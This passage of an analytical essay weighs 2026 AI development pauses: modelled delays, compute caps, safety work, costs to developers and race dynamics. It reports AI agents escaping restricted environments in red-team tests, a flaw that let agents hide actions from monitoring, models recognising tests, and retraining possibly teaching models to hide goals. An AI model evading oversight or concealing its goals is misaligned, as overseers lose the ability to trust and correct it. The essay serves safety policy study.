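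This structure probably explains much of the small estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay. A developer's accumulated training compute changes little in six weeks, while its software keeps improving. The standard simulation also applies each software improvement retroactively to all past training. But a company benefits from most training methods only after it spends compute using them, so holding back its largest run should cause a longer delay than the simulation implies. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is only slightly too low.

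The estimates for waiting periods are more likely to be too high. For the 60 to 90 day version, Lifland "generously" assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, but Amodei proposed a rule for models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under that wording, a company could make a series of small improvements and use each one immediately, unless the law measured them against a fixed earlier model.

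All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high for the longer waiting period. Estimates of the takeoff date also differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. If takeoff comes later, a waiting period that begins in January 2027 will have little effect at first, because AI will not yet be speeding up research much.

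Automation may also speed up research less than the simulation assumes. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, considers limits on how much research can happen in parallel in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company might run a million AI researchers but gain little if most of them have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Depending on how tight these limits are, they could slow or prevent an explosion in AI progress. Epoch AI notes that automation could also help in other ways, such as by making each AI researcher more intelligent. If the limits prove severe, a waiting period would delay progress less, but it would also be less necessary. The AI Futures Project similarly tells sceptics of rapid self-improvement that, if they are right, the rule would burden companies little.

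If only Anthropic kept a waiting period, a rival with comparable models could reach either milestone first. The delay to the technology would then be much smaller than the delay to Anthropic, and might be close to zero.

The people making these estimates want a much stronger slowdown than Anthropic has offered, and a finding that its pretraining delay achieves little supports their case. That is a reason to check their assumptions. However, Lifland called Anthropic's 14-day experiment "non-negligible" and valued it as practice for longer waiting periods.

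### Capping computing power for research

The AI Futures Project's preferred alternative is to limit how much computing power companies may use to make AI more capable. The limit proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cover any use that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and using AI internally for any of these. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power for such work and 19% to serve customers. After the change, it uses 19% for capabilities and 51% for customers, and increases the shares for safety research and for detecting misuse.

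Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They are not very confident in the details of the proposal. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up more durable rules.

| Measure | Modelled median or rough delay | Main assumption |
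|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to SAR and 4 weeks to TED-AI | The company keeps it up throughout takeoff |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months to SAR and 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the intelligence explosion | It starts in January 2027 |

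The cap has a larger modelled effect because it covers nearly every use of computing power that produces new capabilities. A developer that postpones pretraining can move the spare chips to experiments or reinforcement learning, but under a cap it would have to use them for something other than developing new capabilities. The year's delay is also the effect of a cap that stays in place. A company that kept to the cap for only three months would still make some progress during that time, so it would probably delay new capabilities by less than three months.

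ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that a large cut in computing power causes a proportionally smaller loss of capability, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power used. For example, if a developer's research budget normally doubles every year, cutting it to a quarter returns the budget to its level of two years earlier, but the developer keeps its existing models and everything it has learned since then.

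*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a gentler restriction that slows the growth of computing power instead of cutting the amount in use. Halving the growth rate of computing power for training and experiments also halves the growth rate of the task lengths that AI can handle in this model. A four-month doubling time would become eight months, and after a year AI would be six months behind its previous course. However, the model assumes that new algorithms depend only on computing power for experiments, so it rules out an explosion in AI capabilities driven purely by better software. Waiting periods might slow such an explosion even if limits on hardware growth did not.

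Caps on computing power may also leave many discoveries unaffected, because an idea that researchers can test in a small experiment will fit under almost any cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each one. Among improvements that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year. This trend should make caps more effective over time, but Barnett still doubts that caps alone would achieve much.

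A cap set as a percentage of a company's current computing power loosens as the company buys more chips. If its total computing power doubles every year, 15% of the total after two years equals 60% of the original total, almost as much as the company in Larsen and Dean's example used for capabilities research before the cap. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit that would not loosen in this way because it is tied to a fixed date, such as 10% of computing spending at the end of 2026, or none at all. Westover would also consider a six-month waiting period, alongside the cap or instead of it.

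Companies could try to get around either kind of cap. Leicht describes limits on inputs as easy to measure but fairly easy to game. For instance, a developer might sell computing time to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data. The computing power would count as serving a customer, even though it helped train the developer's next model. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

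Caps and waiting periods also slow different parts of takeoff. In August, the AI Futures Project compared its nine-month rule with a cap on computing power for capabilities that would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering. Under the cap, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The project found that the nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the cap at lower capability levels but slowed it more at higher ones. Most of the delay from the cap came relatively early.

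The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late in takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are better able to help with safety research. On that view, waiting periods time the delay better, although a cap produces a longer one. Extra time early on is more valuable if a company's security is poor, because rivals can then steal only weaker models while the company improves its defences. IFP, a think tank, would instead wait until automated AI research passed a threshold of serious risk, then encourage companies to move computing power and staff into serving customers and building applications. This would avoid slowing progress unnecessarily, but a company whose research was already accelerating would have less time to make the change.

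## What safety work fits into a few months

A developer can assign people to safety work without a pause, but a pause can free staff and computers that the stopped stage would have used. It also keeps the developer from building a model before its protections are ready, which matters most when those protections must exist before training begins. For example, filtering harmful material out of pretraining data is much less useful once a model has learned from that material, and a secure computing cluster protects a model's weights best if they have never been stored anywhere else. Staff can improve monitoring software while training continues, but the model gets weaker oversight until those improvements are in place.

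### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI spent much of the summer rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests models. It strengthened the sandboxes for code that models write, cut riskier work off from the internet, and reduced the number of programs and accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. It designed the new controls so that a single breach would not give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

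OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, leaving some other training and testing that involved tools unmonitored. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The monitoring continues to use this computing power after the pause ends.

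The alignment work drew largely on methods OpenAI already had. OpenAI applied its main techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and improved the reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training. A company can make changes like these in weeks because it already knows how to make them. It is harder to establish whether they change a model's goals or only its behaviour in the situations covered by training.

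During the 11-day halt in September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other organisations use. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training with the models' internet access blocked. Blocking access is much simpler than predicting everything a model might do online, but it also stops models from practising on live websites. A developer that wants them to learn web research presumably has to supply saved or simulated pages.

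These repairs show that 11 days is enough to find and fix important flaws, but they don't show that OpenAI found them all. It had added controls in August to keep risky work off the internet, but a configuration error still let a model through in September. In their separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Outside testers are useful partly because a company's own staff and models may share blind spots.

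Anthropic has focused on preventing theft as well as on alignment. According to Mathur, it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its training methods. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, to rely less on code it does not control.

Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei says AI-driven searches are finding issues on a similar scale across the industry, which suggests that other developers have similar backlogs. Anthropic had fixed these issues by the time Amodei explained the pretraining delay, so the total does not measure what six extra weeks can achieve.

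The clearest use of the delay is moving staff to safety work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years of labour, minus the time they need to learn unfamiliar work. That is substantial for engineering tasks that a team can divide up, but less useful for a research problem on which nobody knows what to try next.

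### Work that needs more than labour

How much safety work can be done in a few months depends on what limits it. Extra staff speed up some tasks almost in proportion to their number, but other tasks need a new idea, a long experiment or a model that does not exist yet.

| Safety work | Main bottleneck | What a pause of a few months could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known security flaws | Engineers' time | Most of the urgent repairs |
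| Moving training to isolated systems | Engineering, and moving each type of work separately | A large part, starting with the riskiest work |
| Running existing safety evaluations | Computing power and staff | Several full rounds |
| Checking and repairing RL tasks | Reviewers' time | Many tasks; Anthropic's April freeze lasted about a month |
| Extending monitoring | Building detectors and reducing false alarms | A working system that still needs improvement |
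| Finding out what goals a model has | Missing methods, and no independent record to check answers against | Progress, but no predictable finish |
| Confirming that a method works on stronger models | Access to a stronger model | Tests on existing models only |

Even the engineering can take longer than a short pause. Four weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, it had yet to migrate much of its work on Astra. Migration can be slow because staff have to check each kind of work separately, and a control that suits one experiment may break another.

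A team can evaluate a new model within weeks if the tests already exist, by running it through thousands of tasks in parallel and recording how often it cheats or exceeds its permissions. But if the model can recognise that it is being tested, the team may learn little from its good behaviour about how it will behave in real use. The team would then need better tests, or a way to examine the model's internal workings that does not depend on its cooperation. Another month of the same tests would not solve the problem.

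AI labour could change some of these estimates. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and the September exercise shows why this is plausible. Models can attempt thousands of break-ins at once, and staff can usually confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it. AI systems can therefore do a great deal of searching and repair in a few weeks.

Alignment research is harder to hand over to AI agents, because people cannot always tell whether an answer is right. Suppose a team asks agents to find a training method that removes hidden goals from a model. The agents may run hundreds of experiments and report that one method eliminates every sign of such goals, but that method may instead have taught the model to hide them. More agents would produce more candidate methods, but the team would still need a reliable way to choose between them. Misaligned agents might also favour methods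 that left their own goals in place.

AI labour should therefore shorten security work more than research into models' goals, at least until researchers have better ways to check alignment results. Lifland goes further and claims that alignment is probably more than a year or two from a high-confidence solution even if AI accelerates the research, and he calls the companies' plans for that acceleration "nebulous". Reliable ways to check the results would weaken this objection, because AI agents could then make progress without people taking their conclusions on trust.

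### Whether alignment research needs new models

One objection to pausing is that alignment research would stall without new models. Researchers improve a technique by trying it on a capable model, seeing where it fails and fixing it. If a pause confines them to existing models, they may keep refining methods for problems they have largely solved and miss problems that appear only in stronger models.

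People who made this case when GPT-4 was the strongest model pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose language model to study, and much of their work was theoretical or used toy experiments. Critics consider much of it irrelevant to the systems that followed. They add that some of the most useful alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also made models more capable, so a strict ban on capabilities research could block alignment research too.

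The history is weaker evidence about a pause now, because researchers before 2020 lacked capable models. During a pause in late 2026, they would have plenty to study in existing models, whose failures include breaking into computer systems and evading restrictions. They are unlikely to run out of things to learn from these models in six weeks, or even six months. The objection is much stronger against a ten-year pause, during which new findings from the same models would probably become rarer.

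Anthropic's delay stops only pretraining, so its alignment researchers can still change existing models and observe the results. A halt to all training would give them fewer ways to test their ideas.

Supporters of a later pause argue that companies should save their limited pause time for when their models are most capable. Those models would resemble the dangerous ones more closely, and a month of work with a model that can design and run good experiments might accomplish more than a year of work now.

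Waiting is also risky, because the most useful model for alignment research may be the first that can sabotage it. Security is another reason to start early. Isolated clusters should be ready before the dangerous model is, because later security fixes can't recover stolen weights.

Much of this dispute depends on whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models also work on the next. Suppose a method has a 75% chance of carrying over to each new generation, and researchers never retest it. After four generations, the chance that it still works is about 32%. If researchers test the method on every new model and repair it when it fails, they are much more likely to have one that works, but they need access to each model and enough time to do this. That favours repeated short pauses over one long pause. This argument assumes that people will notice a failure and still be able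 to correct it.

Some researchers want a pause because they reject that assumption. They would use the time to look for principles that hold for models far stronger than today's, so that safety does not depend on discovering each failure after it happens. They might make progress by comparing small models with larger existing ones to see whether a method still works as size increases. One possible historical test would ask whether several years of experiments with GPT-4o, a much weaker OpenAI model, could have produced methods that prevented the Hugging Face attack. If not, further work on today's models may also give little protection against much stronger ones. Nobody has tested this, and the answer is far from obvious.

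### How much time would be enough

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long the safety work will take, but neither suggests that six weeks is enough. Amodei thinks careful training, good tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks "very small". On this view, a short delay is worthwhile if it lets Anthropic train its next model with better data and security, even if alignment research remains unfinished.

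Lifland wants many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so his plan probably depends on an international agreement. He wants to prevent the development of AIs that could threaten humanity's survival until researchers know with high confidence how to build them safely. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. So he also accepts that rivals may end a pause before the research is done.

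Some people support a long pause even though they do not expect it to solve alignment. If a disaster is coming, they would rather it came ten years later. This argument hardly applies to a pause that delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

A few months should be enough to complete a defined list of repairs and tests, and the 2026 pauses are good evidence of this. A few months would be enough to make much more powerful systems safe only if alignment is already close to solved or AI labour will soon solve it, and the pauses provide almost no evidence for either.

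### Deciding that the work is finished

A pause can end on a fixed date or when the developer reaches a stated result. A date is easy to announce, and staff, customers and rivals can plan around it. But the work may not be done by then, as Toner warned, and people who dislike the pause can wait for it to end.

Making the restart depend on a stated result ties it to the purpose of the pause. For example, before training stops, a developer might require outside testers to spend two weeks trying to evade its monitoring, and allow a restart only if staff detect at least a set share of the attempts. The developer then has a reason to do the safety work quickly and well. Amodei favors rules that block training until safeguards exist for a similar reason. He is more enthusiastic about them than about limits on computing power because they create incentives to build safer technology, according to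 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

A developer might choose an easy result, or lower the standard when it proves hard to reach. In August, OpenAI required "more evidence of alignment" before its largest RL run. That gave its researchers a direction, but an outsider could not have used it to judge whether the restart on 28 August was premature. OpenAI sensibly raised its safety and security requirements while the run was on hold, but a company that writes its conditions for resuming during a pause can fit them to what it has already achieved.

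Security conditions are the easiest to state precisely. Anthropic held back some releases because the classifiers it uses to detect harmful requests did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. A company can express such a standard as the share of known attacks a classifier must catch and the share of innocent requests it may block. A condition such as "the model has no dangerous hidden goals" has no comparable measure. Researchers have also proposed keeping a model's reasoning readable as a condition for further development.

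Where no single measurement is enough, a developer could write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To restart training, the developer might argue that the model's environment would contain it, that monitoring would catch an escape attempt, and that staff could shut the model down in time, and give evidence for each claim. Reviewers could then challenge specific weaknesses instead of a general assurance, though they would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

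So far, the companies have made that decision themselves. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who come from organisations including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could report whether it met a condition, but that doesn't give them the power to prevent a restart. Johnson reports Amodei's suggestion that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. That body would presumably also need a say in when the pause ends, or a company could resume as soon as attention moved elsewhere.

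Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He still supports giving the government the power to block training, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits. Requiring a minimum pause length and a published result, judged by someone other than the developer, would deal with the most obvious problems, but it would not help much if the tests were inconclusive.

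Tests of a model's goals are likely to be inconclusive. Suppose a developer retrains a model that behaved suspiciously and it passes every evaluation, but researchers think it may have recognised the tests. Halfway through the pause, the developer cannot tell whether retraining fixed the problem or made the model better at hiding it. As rivals catch up, managers will be tempted to treat a lack of clear evidence of danger as evidence of safety. To prevent this, the developer should decide before the pause which of the two is required to end it.

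### Incentives inside a pause

Critics doubt that frontier developers are good places to do safety research during a pause. The developers' staff have built careers around making models more capable, and the companies have the computers and contracts to resume training quickly. Capabilities researchers might keep looking for better training methods without technically training a frontier model, or leave for a start-up that is not pausing. If a government imposed the pause, the company might mislead officials to end it sooner.

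Pressure from investors strengthens these incentives. Scripps News notes that Anthropic faces pressure to maintain its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations after its stock market debut on 19 November. Investors can see a late product more easily than a security flaw that nobody exploited. Managers may therefore favour safety work with visible results, such as a large number of fixed issues, over research that might reveal a reason to wait longer.

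Frontier developers employ many of the people best placed to do the work. They know how the models were trained and can study new ones months before outsiders. Amodei also argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies take an interest in a practice when candidates cite it as their reason for declining their offers. This gives companies an incentive to be seen using a pause well, though a weaker one for work that candidates cannot see or judge.

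Some people who want companies to prepare for a pause propose measuring how companies use it. They want a pausing company to use more than half of its computing power for safety and move more than half of its capabilities researchers to useful safety projects. They also want safety's share of its resources raised above 10% beforehand, because jumping from 2% to 50% would be chaotic and waste much of the pause. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is significant, but probably falls well short of half its capabilities researchers.

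These shares are useful as warning signs, but they measure effort rather than results, and a company could relabel ordinary research as safety work. Another option is to ask the developer mainly to maintain the pause and give independent researchers access to its models. These researchers would have less reason than the developer to declare the work finished early, but they would need time to learn the systems, and wider access would increase the risk of the models being stolen. In a six-week pause, the company's own staff will have to do most of the work. Independent researchers could contribute much more to a pause of several months, especially if they already had access when it began.

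## What a pause costs the developer that makes it

A pause uses up some of a developer's lead. A full six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The middle of Amodei's range for the lead over China is nine months, and the same delay uses up only a sixth of that.

The lead over an American rival matters more for sales, because the rival competes for the same customers, while the lead over China matters more to people who worry about which country builds powerful AI first. Anthropic hopes that democracies can have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. If all American developers paused together, they would reduce only their lead over China.

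If a developer saves its lead for a later, more useful pause, a rival may catch up first. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months. This is a reason to pause while ahead, although a developer can also use its lead to earn money and hire people, which may help it stay ahead.

### What the developer loses

A developer that delays a model also delays the income from it, and loses some of that income permanently. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The price of AI text processing fell by 97% in under two years, so a late model may also sell for less. Open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. A developer that released its next model four months late might be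 selling something similar to what customers could get for free.

Some customers stay with a developer after a rival releases a better model. PitchBook's researchers argue that businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems that they cannot easily replace it. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

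Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of what a pause would cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If that growth had come six weeks later, revenue for the quarter would have been about 16%, or $2.6bn, lower. A delay of two to three days, Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's hold on pretraining, would have cost about $170m in revenue. Since Anthropic owes much of its computing bill regardless of sales, most of the lost revenue would come out of profit.

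Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417bn to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Six weeks of that capacity costs about $4.3bn. The money is wasted only if the chips sit idle, and a hold on pretraining need not idle them. A broad halt like OpenAI's in September probably leaves more chips idle, unless enough customers are waiting for capacity.

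A pause may also drive away researchers who want to build the strongest models. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But a company can lose people by moving fast, too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months.

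Since November, Anthropic has also had to consider public shareholders. Analysts in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tell investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how the company makes money from its best models. These shareholders have little formal power to end a pause. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that a trust run by people with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

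Investors can still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' holdings and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The company could withstand this for some time. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131bn on hand when it filed its prospectus.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a three-month lead, and each month of lead is worth $1bn. Being overtaken would cost it another $20bn. If it pauses, its safety work reduces the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Such an accident would cost the developer $100bn and society as a whole $10tn. For simplicity, the pause delays the developer's models by its full length, and the safety benefit is the same whether the pause lasts six weeks or four months.

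| | Six-week pause | Four-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lost lead | $1.5bn | $3bn |
| Cost of being overtaken | None | $20bn |
| Developer's benefit from lower accident risk | $1bn | $1bn |
| **Developer's net result if its rival continues** | **−$0.5bn** | **−$22bn** |
| **Developer's net result if its rival also pauses** | **+$1bn** | **+$1bn** |
| Society's benefit from lower accident risk | $100bn | $100bn |

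If the rival continues, the developer loses $0.5bn on the six-week pause, even though society gains $100bn from the lower risk. The developer would bear only 1% of the cost of an accident, so it has far too little financial reason to prevent one.

The four-month pause costs the developer much more than the six-week pause because its rival overtakes it. To cover its costs, the developer would have to reduce the accident risk by 23 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the six-week pause. The longer pause may also be worth less to society than the table suggests, because the safety benefit disappears if the rival that takes the lead is one percentage point more likely to cause an accident. Any pause also delays useful products.

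A developer does not know exactly how far ahead it is. If there is a one-in-ten chance that its rival is less than six weeks behind, a six-week pause has an additional expected cost of about $2bn, more than the value of the lost lead. Cautious managers might therefore refuse even a short pause that their best estimate of the lead would allow.

The result also depends on the effective delay. If the six-week pause delays the developer's models by only three days, the lost lead is worth about $0.1bn and the developer gains $0.9bn overall. A narrow pause can therefore be profitable if staff use it for valuable security work. Anthropic's hold on pretraining may be a pause of this kind, in which case it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety.

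Making developers liable for accidents would give them a stronger reason to pause, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. A developer worth $1tn could cover at most a tenth of the damage in this example, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth at most $10bn to it. That is enough to justify a six-week pause but not a four-month one.

### When the rival pauses too

If both companies pause for the same length of time, the developer keeps its three-month lead and gains $1bn from the lower accident risk. In practice, it would also have to pay for idle hardware and wait longer for revenue, which could easily cost more than $1bn in a long pause. Companies outside the agreement could also catch up.

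Each company would nevertheless prefer to keep working while the other paused. For a six-week pause, the developer's results, compared with neither company pausing, are:

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer continues** | 0 | +$1.5bn |
| **Developer pauses** | −$0.5bn | +$1bn |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns more by continuing. If the rival faces similar figures, both continue, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted there, concludes that companies must coordinate to slow down. An agreement would need a way to catch a company that secretly continued, or a penalty large enough to outweigh its $0.5bn gain.

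The table leaves out the effect of one company's accident on the others. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Each company therefore benefits somewhat when its rival is careful. This makes a joint pause more attractive, but each company is still tempted to let its rival do all the pausing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme version of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

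A team that wins safely receives 1, a team that loses to a safe winner receives 1 − *e*, and every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. The multiplier-free term *e*, which the authors call "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat, with an expected result of (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. Or it can reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d* and win the race, with an expected result of about *s* − *d*. The runner-up accepts defeat only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* can be no higher than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose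 without being overtaken is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. This limit rises to 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, and falls to zero if there is no lead.

In this model, too, a team's lead limits how much it can slow down for safety without falling behind. A team that pauses without an agreement reduces its lead, and may then feel pressured to take more risks when it resumes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The danger in this last finding comes from knowing how close the race is, so it does not count against disclosing safety practices.

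The model fits today's market poorly, because several companies are making money from AI and the runner-up can win customers back with its next AI model. It may fit better if AI begins to automate its own development and a small lead grows quickly. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves such self-improvement. If Anthropic's managers believe that, they will value a month's lead far more than last quarter's sales suggest.

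### Evidence of willingness

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards were missing, whatever its rivals did. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed only if it has a significant lead, and only until it loses that lead or has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

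Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the change in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The new promise is weaker, but it may be more believable, because managers are more likely to keep a promise that costs less. In the worked example, Anthropic would end the four-month pause after three months, when its lead ran out, and lose $3bn instead of $23bn. But the policy provides the least protection in a close race, because a developer with no lead has no duty to stop, however dangerous its next model might be. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead.

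In its October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay to potential investors. It also warned them that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue, and that its directors' duties might conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

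The general warnings are weak evidence because companies have legal reasons to list almost anything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The delay is stronger evidence because Anthropic was describing a decision it had already made.

Mowshowitz is less impressed by the filing as a whole. He thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he concludes that it will not limit the pace of development unless the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period on its own, but it wants the law to impose a much longer one on every frontier developer. This fits the worked example, where a developer can manage a short delay alone but needs its rivals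 to join a long one.

Holding back Mythos was probably more expensive. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a post quoted by Tech Trenches. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he also said the wait gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities. Much of the benefit therefore went to people outside Anthropic, so this is better evidence of willingness to pause than a delay that mainly protects the company's own weights. But Anthropic's staff could presumably use Mythos throughout, so the company gave up sales rather than the model's help with research.

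Amodei named Mythos as one of several costly choices, along with not selling to companies based in China and filtering biological information aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had a substantial cost, but believes that other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is plausible for such a broad halt, but OpenAI has not given a figure. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that, in the same statement, OpenAI called shared standards essential to keep cautious companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage. Making that argument gives a company a reason to emphasise the cost of caution, though one that is selling shares also has a reason to play it down. Outsiders would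 learn more from figures for idle computing time, postponed launches and lost contracts.

This evidence suggests that developers will accept moderate losses, especially after an incident or when they have a comfortable lead. No developer has, at least publicly, paused knowing that a rival would overtake it, so nobody knows whether one would.

### What the sceptics say

Tech Trenches' first complaint is that Anthropic kept selling new models. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule," the blogger writes. This is true, but a delay to pretraining would not affect products until months later, when the postponed model was due. The launches show that Anthropic protected its current income, but the delay could still cost it money later.

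A second complaint is that only Anthropic knows how firm the original November date was. If its engineers would have missed that date anyway, Anthropic lost less than six weeks of lead by pausing.

Tech Trenches also argues that safety warnings serve as marketing, because they keep appearing near product launches and fundraising. The blogger admits to having no proof that the timing was deliberate. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay would appear within a few weeks of a launch, so the dates alone are weak evidence. If the warnings were marketing, they also failed to convince many of the people who care most about safety. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's offices on the day of its market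 debut.

A pause can be costly even if it is good marketing. If customers, recruits and officials reward companies for pausing, the net cost falls and companies will pause more often. Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top".

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published by The Conversation, suggests that companies might also want a slowdown because it could put off stricter laws, give overstretched companies time to concentrate on profits, and provide an excuse if progress was stalling anyway. The last suggestion fits poorly with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A wish to avoid stricter laws is more plausible, since voluntary pauses make it easier to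 argue that companies can govern themselves. But in his November essay, Amodei asked for binding legislation and said that nobody should rely completely on self-regulation by large technology companies.

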